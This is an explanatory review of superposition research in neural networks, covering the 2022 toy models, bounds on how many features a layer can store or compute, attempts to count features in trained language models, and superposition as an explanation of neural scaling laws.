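# Superposition toy models and their influence on model width, sparsity and compression

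## What the toy models show, and what would count as influence

Superposition occurs in a neural network when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture shows a dog's ear". A layer outputs a list of numbers, and the length of the list is its number of dimensions. If each feature needed its own number, a layer with 1,000 dimensions could represent at most 1,000 features. Under superposition, each feature has a direction in the space of possible lists, and the directions overlap. This lets the layer represent more features, but they interfere with one another somewhat.

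In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which they believed gave the first unambiguous demonstration of superposition. They trained networks small enough to inspect weight by weight, using artificial data whose features they had chosen, and saw superposition appear as they made the features rarer. They worked in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, and wanted to know why the parts of real networks are so hard to label. But a theory of how many features fit into a layer also bears on engineering decisions, such as how wide to make the layer, how much of the network to run on each input, and how much of it to remove after training. Whether the theory influenced engineers is a historical question that needs separate evidence.

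### Features, neurons and directions

Elhage and colleagues use "neuron" only for a dimension that the architecture singles out, usually because a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks have neurons in this sense, but the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block reads and adds to, does not. One could rotate the residual stream's axes and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing the network's behavior. "Width" can therefore mean the number of neurons or the number of dimensions, and the two may differ within one model.

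A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Most neurons in large language models seem to be polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons must serve several features.

Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a simple counterexample. If two features start on separate neurons and their directions are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, yet the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The survey also covers experiments in which polysemantic neurons arose by chance from random initialization, in networks with room for every feature. A count of polysemantic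 neurons is therefore a poor measure of superposition.

"Feature" is the least precisely defined of these terms. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions and leaned towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admitted was slightly circular. Toy models avoid this difficulty because the experimenter specifies the features, whereas nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model.

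The idea of superposition is older than the 2022 toy models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of the features inside Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, traces the modern notion to earlier work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. It also points to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics concerned with recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few measurements. The toy models added a case in which researchers could observe superposition and find out what controlled it.

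### The 2022 model

The input is a list x of n features. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S, the feature sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. At S = 0.99, a feature is active on 1% of inputs. The set-up assumes that in real data most features are rare, there are more features than neurons, and some features matter more to the task than others.

The network squeezes x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild x:

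h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ that stands for feature i. The same matrix, transposed, does the reading back, by measuring how far h points along each feature's direction. The list b holds adjustable offsets, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Training minimizes a squared error,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

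where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. After training, a column of length close to 1 means that the network represents the feature, and a column of length close to 0 means that it has dropped it.

With five features and two dimensions, what the network represents depends on sparsity. When all features are always active, the two most important get a dimension each, at right angles, and the other three are not represented. At 80% sparsity the network represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, which Elhage and colleagues call antipodal. At 90% it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger versions behave in much the same way. With 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features start to share dimensions first as sparsity increases, and the results for 80 features and 20 dimensions looked like a rescaled copy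 of the same picture. The group also trained a version without the ReLU. At every level of sparsity, it represented only as many features as it had dimensions, and these were the most important ones.

The ReLU matters because of how it changes the cost of overlap. For the linear network, the loss behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum is the loss from features the network leaves out, so representing a feature reduces it. The second is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features with overlapping directions. In a linear network, representing an extra feature always increases the second sum by at least as much as it reduces the first.

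If features are rare enough, an input seldom contains more than one. When only feature i is active, the error it causes at an inactive feature j is the square of ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢxᵢ + bⱼ), weighted by importance. If the two features' directions point away from each other, the product is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and the overlap causes no error. A slightly negative bⱼ can also remove the error from a small positive overlap, but it slightly reduces feature j's output when j is active.

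Shi and colleagues illustrate the limits of this with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength t, its own readout is t and the other two are −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three features are active at equal strength, the directions cancel and h is zero, so no readout could distinguish the input from one with no active features.

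### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, two features, A and B, are each either on or off, independently, and each is on 1% of the time. The network stores them in a single number with weights 1 and −1, so h = A − B, then reads A back as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). This is the 2022 network with n = 2, m = 1 and no offset, in a version that Shi and colleagues solve exactly.

| Input | How often | h | ReLU reading of A | ReLU reading of B | Best linear reading of A |
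|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither on | 98.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| A only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| B only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.49 |
| both on | 0.01% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only on the last line, when the features are both active and cancel. That happens on 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in 10,000. The readout accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance, and this figure approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

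A linear readout estimates A as a straight-line function of h. To be correct, the estimate would have to be 1 when h is 1 and 0 when h is 0 or −1, which no straight line can do. Any slope that raises the estimate when A is on lowers it when B is on. The best compromise is a slope of one half, which accounts for exactly half of the variance of A. Making the features rarer does not help, because the errors become rarer at the same rate as the feature itself. A researcher who gets a poor score from a linear probe and concludes that the feature is absent from the network may therefore be using the wrong readout.

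Sharing the dimension also produces less error than giving it to A alone and always guessing "off" for B, which would have an average squared error of 0.01. The shared code gets both features wrong, but only in a collision, so its error is 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002, fifty times less. In this comparison, sharing has the lower error whenever the features are on less than half the time.

### How sharp the transition is

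Elhage and colleagues used the same two-feature network to find when features begin to share a dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth of the first's to ten times as much, and varied how often the features were active from always down to 1% of the time. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The network either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension and dropped the first, or stored both in that dimension as opposites. They also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly. Where the loss curves cross, the best arrangement changes abruptly, so a feature jumps between a dedicated dimension and a shared one. They called this a phase change, by analogy with freezing water.

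The jump into superposition matters to anyone hoping to design models without it. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) argues that if superposition is a phase with a sharp boundary, every model may have a regime in which it is completely absent. The question is then what we would have to give up to reach that regime.

Later analysis suggests that the phase boundary is less sharp. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without biases, and found that the best weights change smoothly with sparsity in part of the phase diagram. He also found a solution that the original calculation had missed. When both features are common and important, they can have nearly the same weight, about 0.71, and the network does not distinguish them.

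In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same kind of network at a much larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. They varied the network's width, here the number of hidden dimensions. In narrow networks, the features split into a group with substantial directions and a group with almost none, even though all the features were statistically identical. As the network widened, the first group grew continuously until it included every feature.

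This does not contradict the 2022 result, because one experiment tracks what happens to a single extra feature and the other measures what share of a whole population of features is represented. Still, the larger networks represented more features than they had dimensions at every width Guo and colleagues tried. Widening them took them from partial to complete superposition. How the crossover width depends on the number of active features is part of the larger subject of layer capacity.

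### Shapes, neurons and the step to real networks

The 2022 paper also tested 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the average share of a dimension per feature stayed at one half over a wide range instead of falling smoothly, because antipodal pairs were such an efficient arrangement. Individual features also clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles) and 2/5 (pentagons). The group suspected that some of this was peculiar to the toy model, and the arrangements do differ when features are correlated. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) analyses features that tend to occur together, and finds arrangements in which interference reinforces the right answer. Overlap helps in such cases, so it would be a mistake to treat all of it as noise to filter out.

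None of the networks described so far has neurons in the strict sense, because h can be rotated freely. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer as well, features began to line up with individual neurons. The neurons were polysemantic when few features were active per input and monosemantic when many were, and at intermediate levels the same network contained both types. In a further experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, it computed usable approximations for more features than it had neurons, so networks can use superposition for computation as well as storage.

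The basic results are solid. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced parts of them before or soon after publication, though Redwood found that the map of the transition looks quite different with other activation functions. It is much less clear which results carry over to large models. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to generalize, but doubted that the geometry would. Four years later, Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from other causes. An engineer who applied the theory to a large model would therefore be relying on a well-supported analogy with the toy models.

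### Four design choices and three kinds of sparsity

Layer width is the number of dimensions or neurons in a layer. Designers set it before training, and a wider layer uses more memory and computation.

A mixture-of-experts model has layers split into blocks, called experts, and a router that activates only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model can therefore hold many more weights than it uses for any one token.

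Pruning sets chosen weights of a trained network to zero to make it cheaper to run.

Quantization stores weights or activations with fewer bits each. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Both are used to keep most of a good model's performance in less space.

"Sparsity" has different meanings in several of these settings. Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature is active across inputs. In the toy models it is a chosen parameter of the data, while in a real model it depends on the text or images and on what the network has learned to detect. Weight sparsity is the share of a network's weights that are zero, so a network with half its weights pruned has 50% weight sparsity. Expert sparsity is how small a fraction of the experts is active for each token, so a layer that activates 2 of its 64 experts is using about 3% of them.

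These quantities can vary independently. In the two-feature example, feature sparsity is 99% but weight sparsity is zero, since the weights are 1 and −1. The toy models are about feature sparsity, so a recommendation about pruning or experts needs a further argument, such as the 2022 paper's suggestion that experts rely on the same rarity of features that superposition does. Each such argument could be wrong even if the toy-model results are right.

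### Telling influence from resemblance

One can construct a superposition explanation for most architectures that work, so it is easy to credit the theory with designs it did not influence. Citations are only partial evidence of influence. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) measured the impact of interpretability and analysis research on natural language processing, using a graph of more than 185,000 papers and a survey of 138 people in the field. The 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability tended to cite interpretability work, but 28 of them were not highly influenced by any of it, according to ratings from Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The study concludes that such papers acknowledge the findings but are probably not driven by them.

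However, in the same study, over a third of the papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on its best-known results proposed new methods, so analysis sometimes leads to design. This influence seems weakest in the area that matters here, the engineering of large language models. Survey respondents rated it the least affected of five subfields, and 31% thought interpretability unimportant for it. But the study's graph grew out of two academic conferences between 2018 and 2023, so it could miss work that companies publish on their own sites, which is where *Toy Models of Superposition* came out. The survey also reached only one industry practitioner who was not a researcher.

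A stricter standard asks how a design came about, and sorts the answers into three categories.

Influence is traceable when the people who made a design change say in writing that superposition research led them to it. A citation in a list of related work is not enough. Even an explicit statement may be unreliable, because people sometimes attach a theoretical motive to a method after finding that it works.

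Explanation after the fact means using superposition to account for a design that already existed. Publication dates are enough to identify many of these cases. For example, mixture-of-experts models were well studied before "Toy Models of Superposition" appeared in September 2022, so the paper did not lead to their invention, even if it helps explain them.

Independent arrival means choosing a design that the theory would favour, but for reasons that do not come from the theory. One example is a team that widens a layer because its own trials gave a lower loss, even if superposition would also justify the choice. Another is an engineer who takes the lesson about sparse signals from compressed sensing, where it was known long before the toy models.

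The toy models clearly influenced research methods. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the company Conjecture wrote that its results had inspired their work on sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to separate overlapping features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* likewise credits the 2022 paper with prompting the effort to decode superposition with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. But researchers use these methods to examine existing models. The methods leave a model's width, experts and weights unchanged, so they do not count as a change in design.

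If a design change can be traced to superposition research, its importance also depends on whether anyone measured its effect, preferably against an ordinary model that is the same size or takes the same compute to run, and on whether any released model adopted it. A method derived entirely from the toy models may have been tested only on networks nearly as small.

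## How many features a layer of a given width can hold or compute

Superposition research comes closer to offering a formula for layer width than for any other design choice. If an engineer knew how many features a layer had to represent and how rare they were, the theory would give a minimum number of dimensions. Another result gives a minimum number of neurons for a layer that must compute new features from the ones it receives. The two minimums differ enormously, and both depend on assumptions about the data and about how the next layer reads the features.

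### Storage when few features are active

The number of feature directions that fit in m dimensions grows exponentially with m if the directions need only be nearly at right angles to each other. This follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result in high-dimensional geometry. Elhage and colleagues gave this growth as one reason to find superposition plausible.

Even when a layer has room for every feature's direction, interference from several active features can add up. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show how to keep it small. Suppose at most k features are active at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and the largest acceptable error is ε. If any two directions overlap by less than ε/k, k active features together contribute an error of less than ε. Randomly chosen directions meet this condition once the layer has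 on the order of k² log n dimensions, where n is the number of features and the constant depends on ε.

Since n appears only inside the logarithm, the required width grows slowly with the number of possible features as long as k stays the same. Going from a million possible features to a billion increases the width by only half.

### Storage at a fixed activation rate

In the toy models, adding features raises k, because an average of (1 − S)n features are active at once at feature sparsity S.

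Elhage and colleagues combined this with a known limit from compressed sensing. To recover a list of n numbers, of which at most k are nonzero, from m measurements, one needs

m = Ω(k log(n/k)).

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times this, once the numbers are large". Substituting k = (1 − S)n gives

m = Ω(−n(1 − S) log(1 − S)).

The formula has a minus sign because the logarithm of a number below one is negative. For a given S, everything that multiplies n is fixed, so the number of features can grow only in proportion to the width. Elhage and colleagues note that the formula also makes sense in terms of information. The quantity −log(1 − S) measures how surprising it is to find a particular feature active, and (1 − S)n is the expected number of active features per input.

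With natural logarithms and the unknown constant set to one, each feature needs 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.046 dimensions at S = 0.99, so a layer can hold about 22 features per dimension. At S = 0.999, each feature needs 0.001 × 6.91 = 0.0069 dimensions, so the layer can hold about 145 per dimension.

| Feature sparsity S | Features per dimension | Features in 4,096 dimensions | Dimensions for a million features |
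|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 18,000 | 230,000 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 89,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.999 | 145 | 590,000 | 6,900 |
| 0.9999 | 1,090 | 4.4 million | 920 |

These figures are rough upper limits, and a trained network is not guaranteed to get near them. The proof turns the toy model into a compressed-sensing method. The method keeps only the k largest entries of the network's output, then solves a small optimization problem to make the answer consistent with the network's hidden vector h. If the network recovers every input with a small error, this method works, so the known limit for such methods applies. The proof also assumes that the matrix W has the restricted isometry property, meaning that it roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. A trained toy model may not meet these conditions, since it often drops unimportant features.

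Elhage and colleagues thought the linear growth was good news for anyone hoping to eliminate superposition. They also noted that the bound allows much more superposition as features become rarer, and hoped this was an artifact of the proof techniques.

### How the answer depends on the decoder

For each input, compressed sensing recovers a sparse list by searching all the lists that could have produced the measurements for the one with the smallest total magnitude. A neural network layer cannot run such a search, because it only takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to each sum.

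To find out how much extra width this restriction requires, Garg and colleagues separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. Features are linearly represented if the layer's activations are a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature. They are linearly accessible if a fixed weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's strength. With linear representation and a search-based decoder, a width of about k log(n/k) is enough. For linear access, they prove that the width must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(n/k), and that k² log n is enough. The required width therefore grows almost with the square of k, the number of active features, instead of in proportion to it.

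If ten of a million features are active, the search needs about 115 dimensions and the fixed linear readout needs between 500 and 1,400, ignoring constants.

The lower bound comes from a table of overlaps, with one row for each readout and one column for each feature direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1 so that each readout responds to its own feature. The table has rank at most m in a layer with m dimensions, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have some sizable entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every large subset of the features. They conclude that at least one readout must overlap substantially with many directions, so some combination of k active features will push that readout's error over the limit.

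Garg and colleagues also found that adding an offset and a nonlinear function to the readout does not significantly raise the number of features. The ReLU did much better than a linear readout in the two-feature example, but that comparison averaged over inputs, so the rare collisions hardly affected it. Garg and colleagues instead require a small error on every input with at most k active features. Shi and colleagues caution that average accuracy under a particular distribution of features can behave differently from this worst-case error.

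The figure of 22 features per dimension depends heavily on the choice of decoder. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, it implies about 89,000 features, of which about 890 are active at once. The random-direction construction would need at least 890², or about 790,000, dimensions to guarantee an accurate linear readout on every such input, whereas giving each feature its own dimension would take only 89,000. A real network that stored 22 features per dimension at this sparsity would probably make errors on some inputs, since its next layer cannot run the search.

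### Why computing features takes more width

Most layers have to combine the features they receive into new ones, not just store them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proved the first lower bounds on the width this requires.

In the main example, the inputs are yes-or-no features, and each of the m′ outputs is the AND of two of them. For instance, "this text is in French" and "this text is about cooking" combine into "this is a French text about cooking". From here on, n is the number of neurons in a layer, not the number of features.

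The proof counts the functions that a fixed architecture can compute with different parameters. The ANDs of any m′ pairs of inputs can appear at the output in m′! orders. Each order is a different function, so each needs its own setting of the parameters. Parameters that take up B bits have only 2^B possible settings, so if the architecture can compute every one of these functions, B must be at least log₂(m′!), which grows like m′ log m′. With 1,000 outputs, this is about 8,530 bits.

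Adler and Shavit present the argument as an exchange between Alice and Bob, who have agreed on a numbering of the functions. Alice reads her message as a number, chooses the function with that number, and sends Bob only the parameters of a network that computes it. Bob runs the network on every input to identify the function, which gives him the message. If the parameters were usually shorter than the message, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

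This version of the proof also covers networks that may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, where ε is less than one half. Bob then sees a slightly corrupted function. Adler and Shavit therefore restrict Alice to functions that differ from one another on more than 2ε of the inputs, so that Bob can pick the nearest one, as in an error-correcting code. Enough functions remain for the bound to keep its form, although the constant gets worse.

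Adler and Shavit restrict the test inputs to the m′ inputs that each make exactly one of the chosen ANDs true. If they included every input with two active features, the correct outputs would all be zero for most inputs, and a network that always output zero could score well without computing any ANDs.

The step from bits to neurons needs assumptions about the architecture. If the network has a constant number of layers, each with an n × n weight matrix, and a constant number of bits per weight, its parameters take up a number of bits proportional to n². So n² must be at least on the order of m′ log m′, which gives

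n = Ω(√(m′ log m′)).

A layer of n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features, meaning no more than some constant times n²/log n. For n = 4,096, n² is about 16.8 million and log₂ n is 12, so the limit is about 1.4 million features if we ignore the constant. Doubling the width to 8,192 neurons raises it to about 5.2 million.

A layer needs far fewer dimensions to store features than to compute them. When the number of active features is fixed, a layer can store m′ yes-or-no features in about log m′ dimensions, so the number it can store grows exponentially with width. The number it can compute grows slightly more slowly than the square of the width, roughly in line with the number of parameters. The proof only counts parameter settings, so it holds for any activation function, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. Adler and Shavit also take the result as a limit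 on how far anyone can compress a model.

### What the counting bound leaves out

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. A trained model computes only one function, which may need far fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues give an example from work by Hänni and colleagues, who designed a network that computes the AND of every pair among d inputs with about √d neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is below Adler and Shavit's minimum for that many outputs. That minimum does not apply here because the task is fixed, so the parameters do not have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order.

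Adler and Shavit reply that designers choose an architecture before training, so it must be able to become many different models. Training it on English text, for example, gives a different function than training it on Mandarin. They suggest shuffling the words of a training corpus. If every sufficiently different shuffle of r words led to a substantially different trained function, then by the same argument the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not prove that shuffles have this effect.

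The bound also depends on whether the outputs must appear in a fixed order. If a network may produce the right set of ANDs in any order, there are fewer functions to tell apart, and the proven minimum falls to the order of m′ bits when errors are allowed. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate the constraint on tasks where order doesn't matter.

### A construction that nearly reaches the bound

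Adler and Shavit also designed a network that computes any such list of ANDs exactly if at most two inputs are active at once. It uses on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, about √(log m′) times the lower bound.

Each output is an AND of two inputs and has its own code, a random subset of the neurons. The network sends both inputs to the neurons in that code, where each active input adds 1 and a bias subtracts 1. The result is 1 if both inputs are active, 0 if only one is, and −1 if neither is. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the neurons in the code are active only when the AND is true.

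Because the codes overlap, one output can cause stray activity in the neurons of another. The network reduces this activity by averaging over the neurons in each code. It then re-encodes the results and rounds small values down to 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. This removes the remaining error, so many such layers can follow one another. The mathematical description uses intermediate vectors much longer than n, but Adler and Shavit multiply the large matrices together beforehand, so the network only has to run n × n matrices.

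This scheme works well when each input affects few outputs. An input that feeds many ANDs would activate too many codes at once, so the full construction handles such inputs separately, assigning codes to inputs instead of outputs.

The number of active features is a more serious limit. Allowing v active inputs instead of two multiplies the required width by a factor on the order of v2^v log m, where m is the number of inputs. The v2^v part is 8 for two active inputs, 10,240 for ten and about 21 million for twenty. The construction shows that the lower bound is nearly tight for very sparse inputs, but it gives no practical width for a layer with dozens of active features.

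### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training can find them, but the absolute-value network in the 2022 paper suggested that it can, at least on a small scale. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed another test case, a network with 50 ReLU neurons trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active inputs. A network that gave each neuron one input and ignored the other 50 would have a loss of 0.0833 per feature. Their network had a lower loss, so it appeared to be computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

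In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the improvement to a side effect of the architecture. The original network passed its inputs through a random embedding and added a copy of them to its output. Because the embedding directions were not exactly at right angles, the copy mixed the inputs slightly. They showed that training this network was equivalent to training a simpler one on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the mixing terms.

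When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. A network first trained with mixing returned to the naive loss as soon as they continued its training without mixing. Up to a point, stronger mixing gave a larger advantage. These results suggest that the network achieved its low loss by fitting the mixing term. The "probably" in the title is fair, because a substitute built by hand from M alone did not reach the trained network's loss. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs and have no error bars.

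Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on both studies, then helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the source of the mixing and changed the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. With squared error, the network still handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it handled all 100 about equally well, and the best alternative without superposition had about 26 times its loss. Fourth powers penalize a few large errors more heavily than many small ones, so ignoring half the inputs adds a lot to the loss. Exponents from 2.5 to 8 had the same effect.

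Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of what the network had learned. Each input activates a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved the activity for one input onto the neurons of another, the output switched to the other input in every case they tried. Networks they built from hand-designed codes, with only three adjustable numbers, came within about 12% of the trained network's loss. The trained network consistently undershoots the right answer, which limits the leakage from active features into inactive ones.

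The code resembles the theorists' designs, but networks do not always learn them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three active inputs. The theoretical constructions connect each neuron to only a few inputs, but in the trained networks every neuron responded to every input, using one of two weights, one positive and one negative, apparently assigned at random. For any pair of inputs, the signs of the two weights divide the neurons into four groups. Adding the activity of the two groups with matching signs and subtracting that of the other two gives the AND, plus some noise from the remaining inputs. With ten or more active inputs, training began to settle on cruder solutions. The number of readout weights was unrestricted, so these networks do not test Adler and Shavit's limit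 on parameters.

Adler and Shavit report that follow-up work found their output codes in small networks trained by ordinary methods. Together, the experiments show that networks can learn to compute in superposition, but that the task and the loss affect whether and how they do it. Language models are trained on neither squared nor fourth-power error, so comparing results under those losses does not establish what happens inside them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites perturbation experiments on large language models as evidence that these models correct errors in specific features, as some of the theoretical designs require.

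Researchers would have to show that later layers use a computed feature, as well as finding it with a linear probe. Shi and colleagues note that suitable random networks, without any training, already make every pairwise AND readable by a linear probe.

### Why the bounds do not give a width

To get a width from the storage formula, an engineer has to know how many features the data contains and how often each is active. Neither number is available for a real model, and the width is very sensitive to both. In the table above, making features ten times rarer cuts the width needed for a million features by a factor of 5 to 7.5.

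The formula also gives every feature the same activation rate and importance, but the right width depends on how much each extra feature would reduce the loss. Elhage and colleagues listed the importance and sparsity curves of real models among their open questions. They thought estimating these curves would probably mean training models of many sizes and inferring the curves from the results.

Constants matter too when the choice is between widths of, say, 4,096 and 8,192. Using base-2 instead of natural logarithms lowers the estimate from 22 features per dimension to 15. Some published bounds are even looser. Shi and colleagues calculate that one formula for the width needed to compute pairwise ANDs contains a factor of about 25 billion when there are a million inputs.

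Finally, the tasks are much simpler than a language model's. Adler and Shavit use yes-or-no features as inputs and square matrices, so the number of neurons equals the number of dimensions. A transformer's feed-forward block usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and it passes on graded values. The limit of 1.4 million features for 4,096 neurons is useful for comparing how storage and computation grow with width, but it doesn't apply directly to such a block.

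### Attempts to count the features in trained networks

The most direct way to estimate how many features a layer holds is to count them in a trained model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports using sparse autoencoders to find about 12 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and considers it quite likely that the full count is orders of magnitude higher. A sparse autoencoder cannot settle the question alone, because researchers choose in advance how many features it can find.

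Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to reduce this dependence by weighting features according to use. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and calculate the share pᵢ of the total activation that belongs to each feature. The effective number of features is then

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ),

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means more effective features than neurons. In toy models, where researchers can see the superposition directly, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it. Networks trained on algorithmic tasks scored no higher than 1, probably because their inputs were not sparse. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the effective number peaked in the early feed-forward layers and then declined.

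Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but this differs from the quantity in the storage bounds. Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F falls to about 2.6, although keeping all four at right angles would still take four dimensions. A feature that appears once in a million words adds almost nothing to F, yet such rare features are the ones superposition is supposed to help a layer store.

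*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead determines the size of the dictionary from the data. The method divides a layer's activations into regions, adding more until new text produces no new ones. In Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, chat text produced 58, 73 and 89 regions at three successively deeper layers, while code produced 44, 42 and 42. An earlier run on the middle layer, with a different resolution and fewer activations, produced 72 for chat and 30 for code. These counts cannot be used in the storage formula either, because regions are not features in the sense of the toy models and their number depends on the chosen resolution.

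A feature count would mean more if the dictionary had a natural size. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one. Suppose each of a layer's activations is a sum of a few directions from a suitably well-behaved set. Then, roughly, any dictionary with even one direction fewer than that set would need twice as many active directions for at least one input if it still described every input exactly. If real activations meet this assumption, researchers would have a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

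## Superposition as an explanation of why wider models do better

The capacity bounds give the smallest width at which a layer could hold a given set of features. They don't show how much an existing design would improve if it were wider, which is what a developer pays for. A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law in its size, so each doubling removes about the same fraction of the loss the model could still avoid. Developers rely on this regularity, called a neural scaling law, for planning, although researchers have not settled what causes it.

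In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that superposition is a large part of the reason wider models do better. A language model with at most a few thousand dimensions has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, along with more abstract features, so their directions must overlap. Widening the model reduces this overlap. They adapted the 2022 toy model to work out how quickly the loss should fall as width increases. Width here means the number of dimensions, m, not the number of neurons.

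### Using weight decay to control superposition

The network is almost the same as the one Elhage and colleagues used, with n features and m dimensions, but the features differ in frequency instead of importance. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 2. Features are numbered from most to least frequent. In most experiments, one feature is active at a time on average. The smaller networks had 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, and the larger ones had 10,240 features and 8 to 1,024 dimensions.

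In the 2022 experiments, the amount of superposition depended on the data. Liu and colleagues wanted to vary it while keeping the data the same, and found that they could do so with weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If η is the learning rate and γ is the strength of the decay, each feature's direction Wᵢ receives an extra update:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ

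A direction keeps its length only if representing its feature reduces the loss enough to offset the shrinkage from weight decay. Rare features contribute little to the loss, so strong weight decay eliminates them first.

For the opposite effect, the group made γ negative and used a different rule:

Wᵢ ← Wᵢ − ηγWᵢ(1/‖Wᵢ‖ − 1)

This pulls every direction towards length 1, however rare the feature. They call it weight growth.

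After training, most directions had a length near 0 or near 1, so Liu and colleagues could count a feature as represented if its direction was longer than one half. With a large positive γ, the networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions, which the group calls weak superposition. With a small or negative γ, the networks represented nearly all the features, which the group calls strong superposition. The method worked across a wide range of feature frequencies.

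### Weak superposition: the loss depends on the data

Suppose a network represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the others. Its loss then comes entirely from the ignored features. An active feature has an average squared value of 4/3, so

L = (4/3)(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ).

How fast the loss falls as m grows depends on how quickly the feature frequencies decline. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1 and many more features than dimensions, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do.

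The losses of the trained networks closely matched this calculation. Many earlier theories of scaling laws also derive a power law in the loss from a power law in the data.

### Strong superposition: the loss falls as 1/m

When a network represents every feature, its loss comes from interference between features, not from omitting them. The interference between two features grows with the square of the overlap between their directions.

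Pythagoras's theorem gives the typical size of this interference. In a space of m dimensions, the squared overlaps between a direction of length 1 and any m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. A randomly chosen direction favours no axis over any other, so its expected squared overlap with any given direction is also 1/m.

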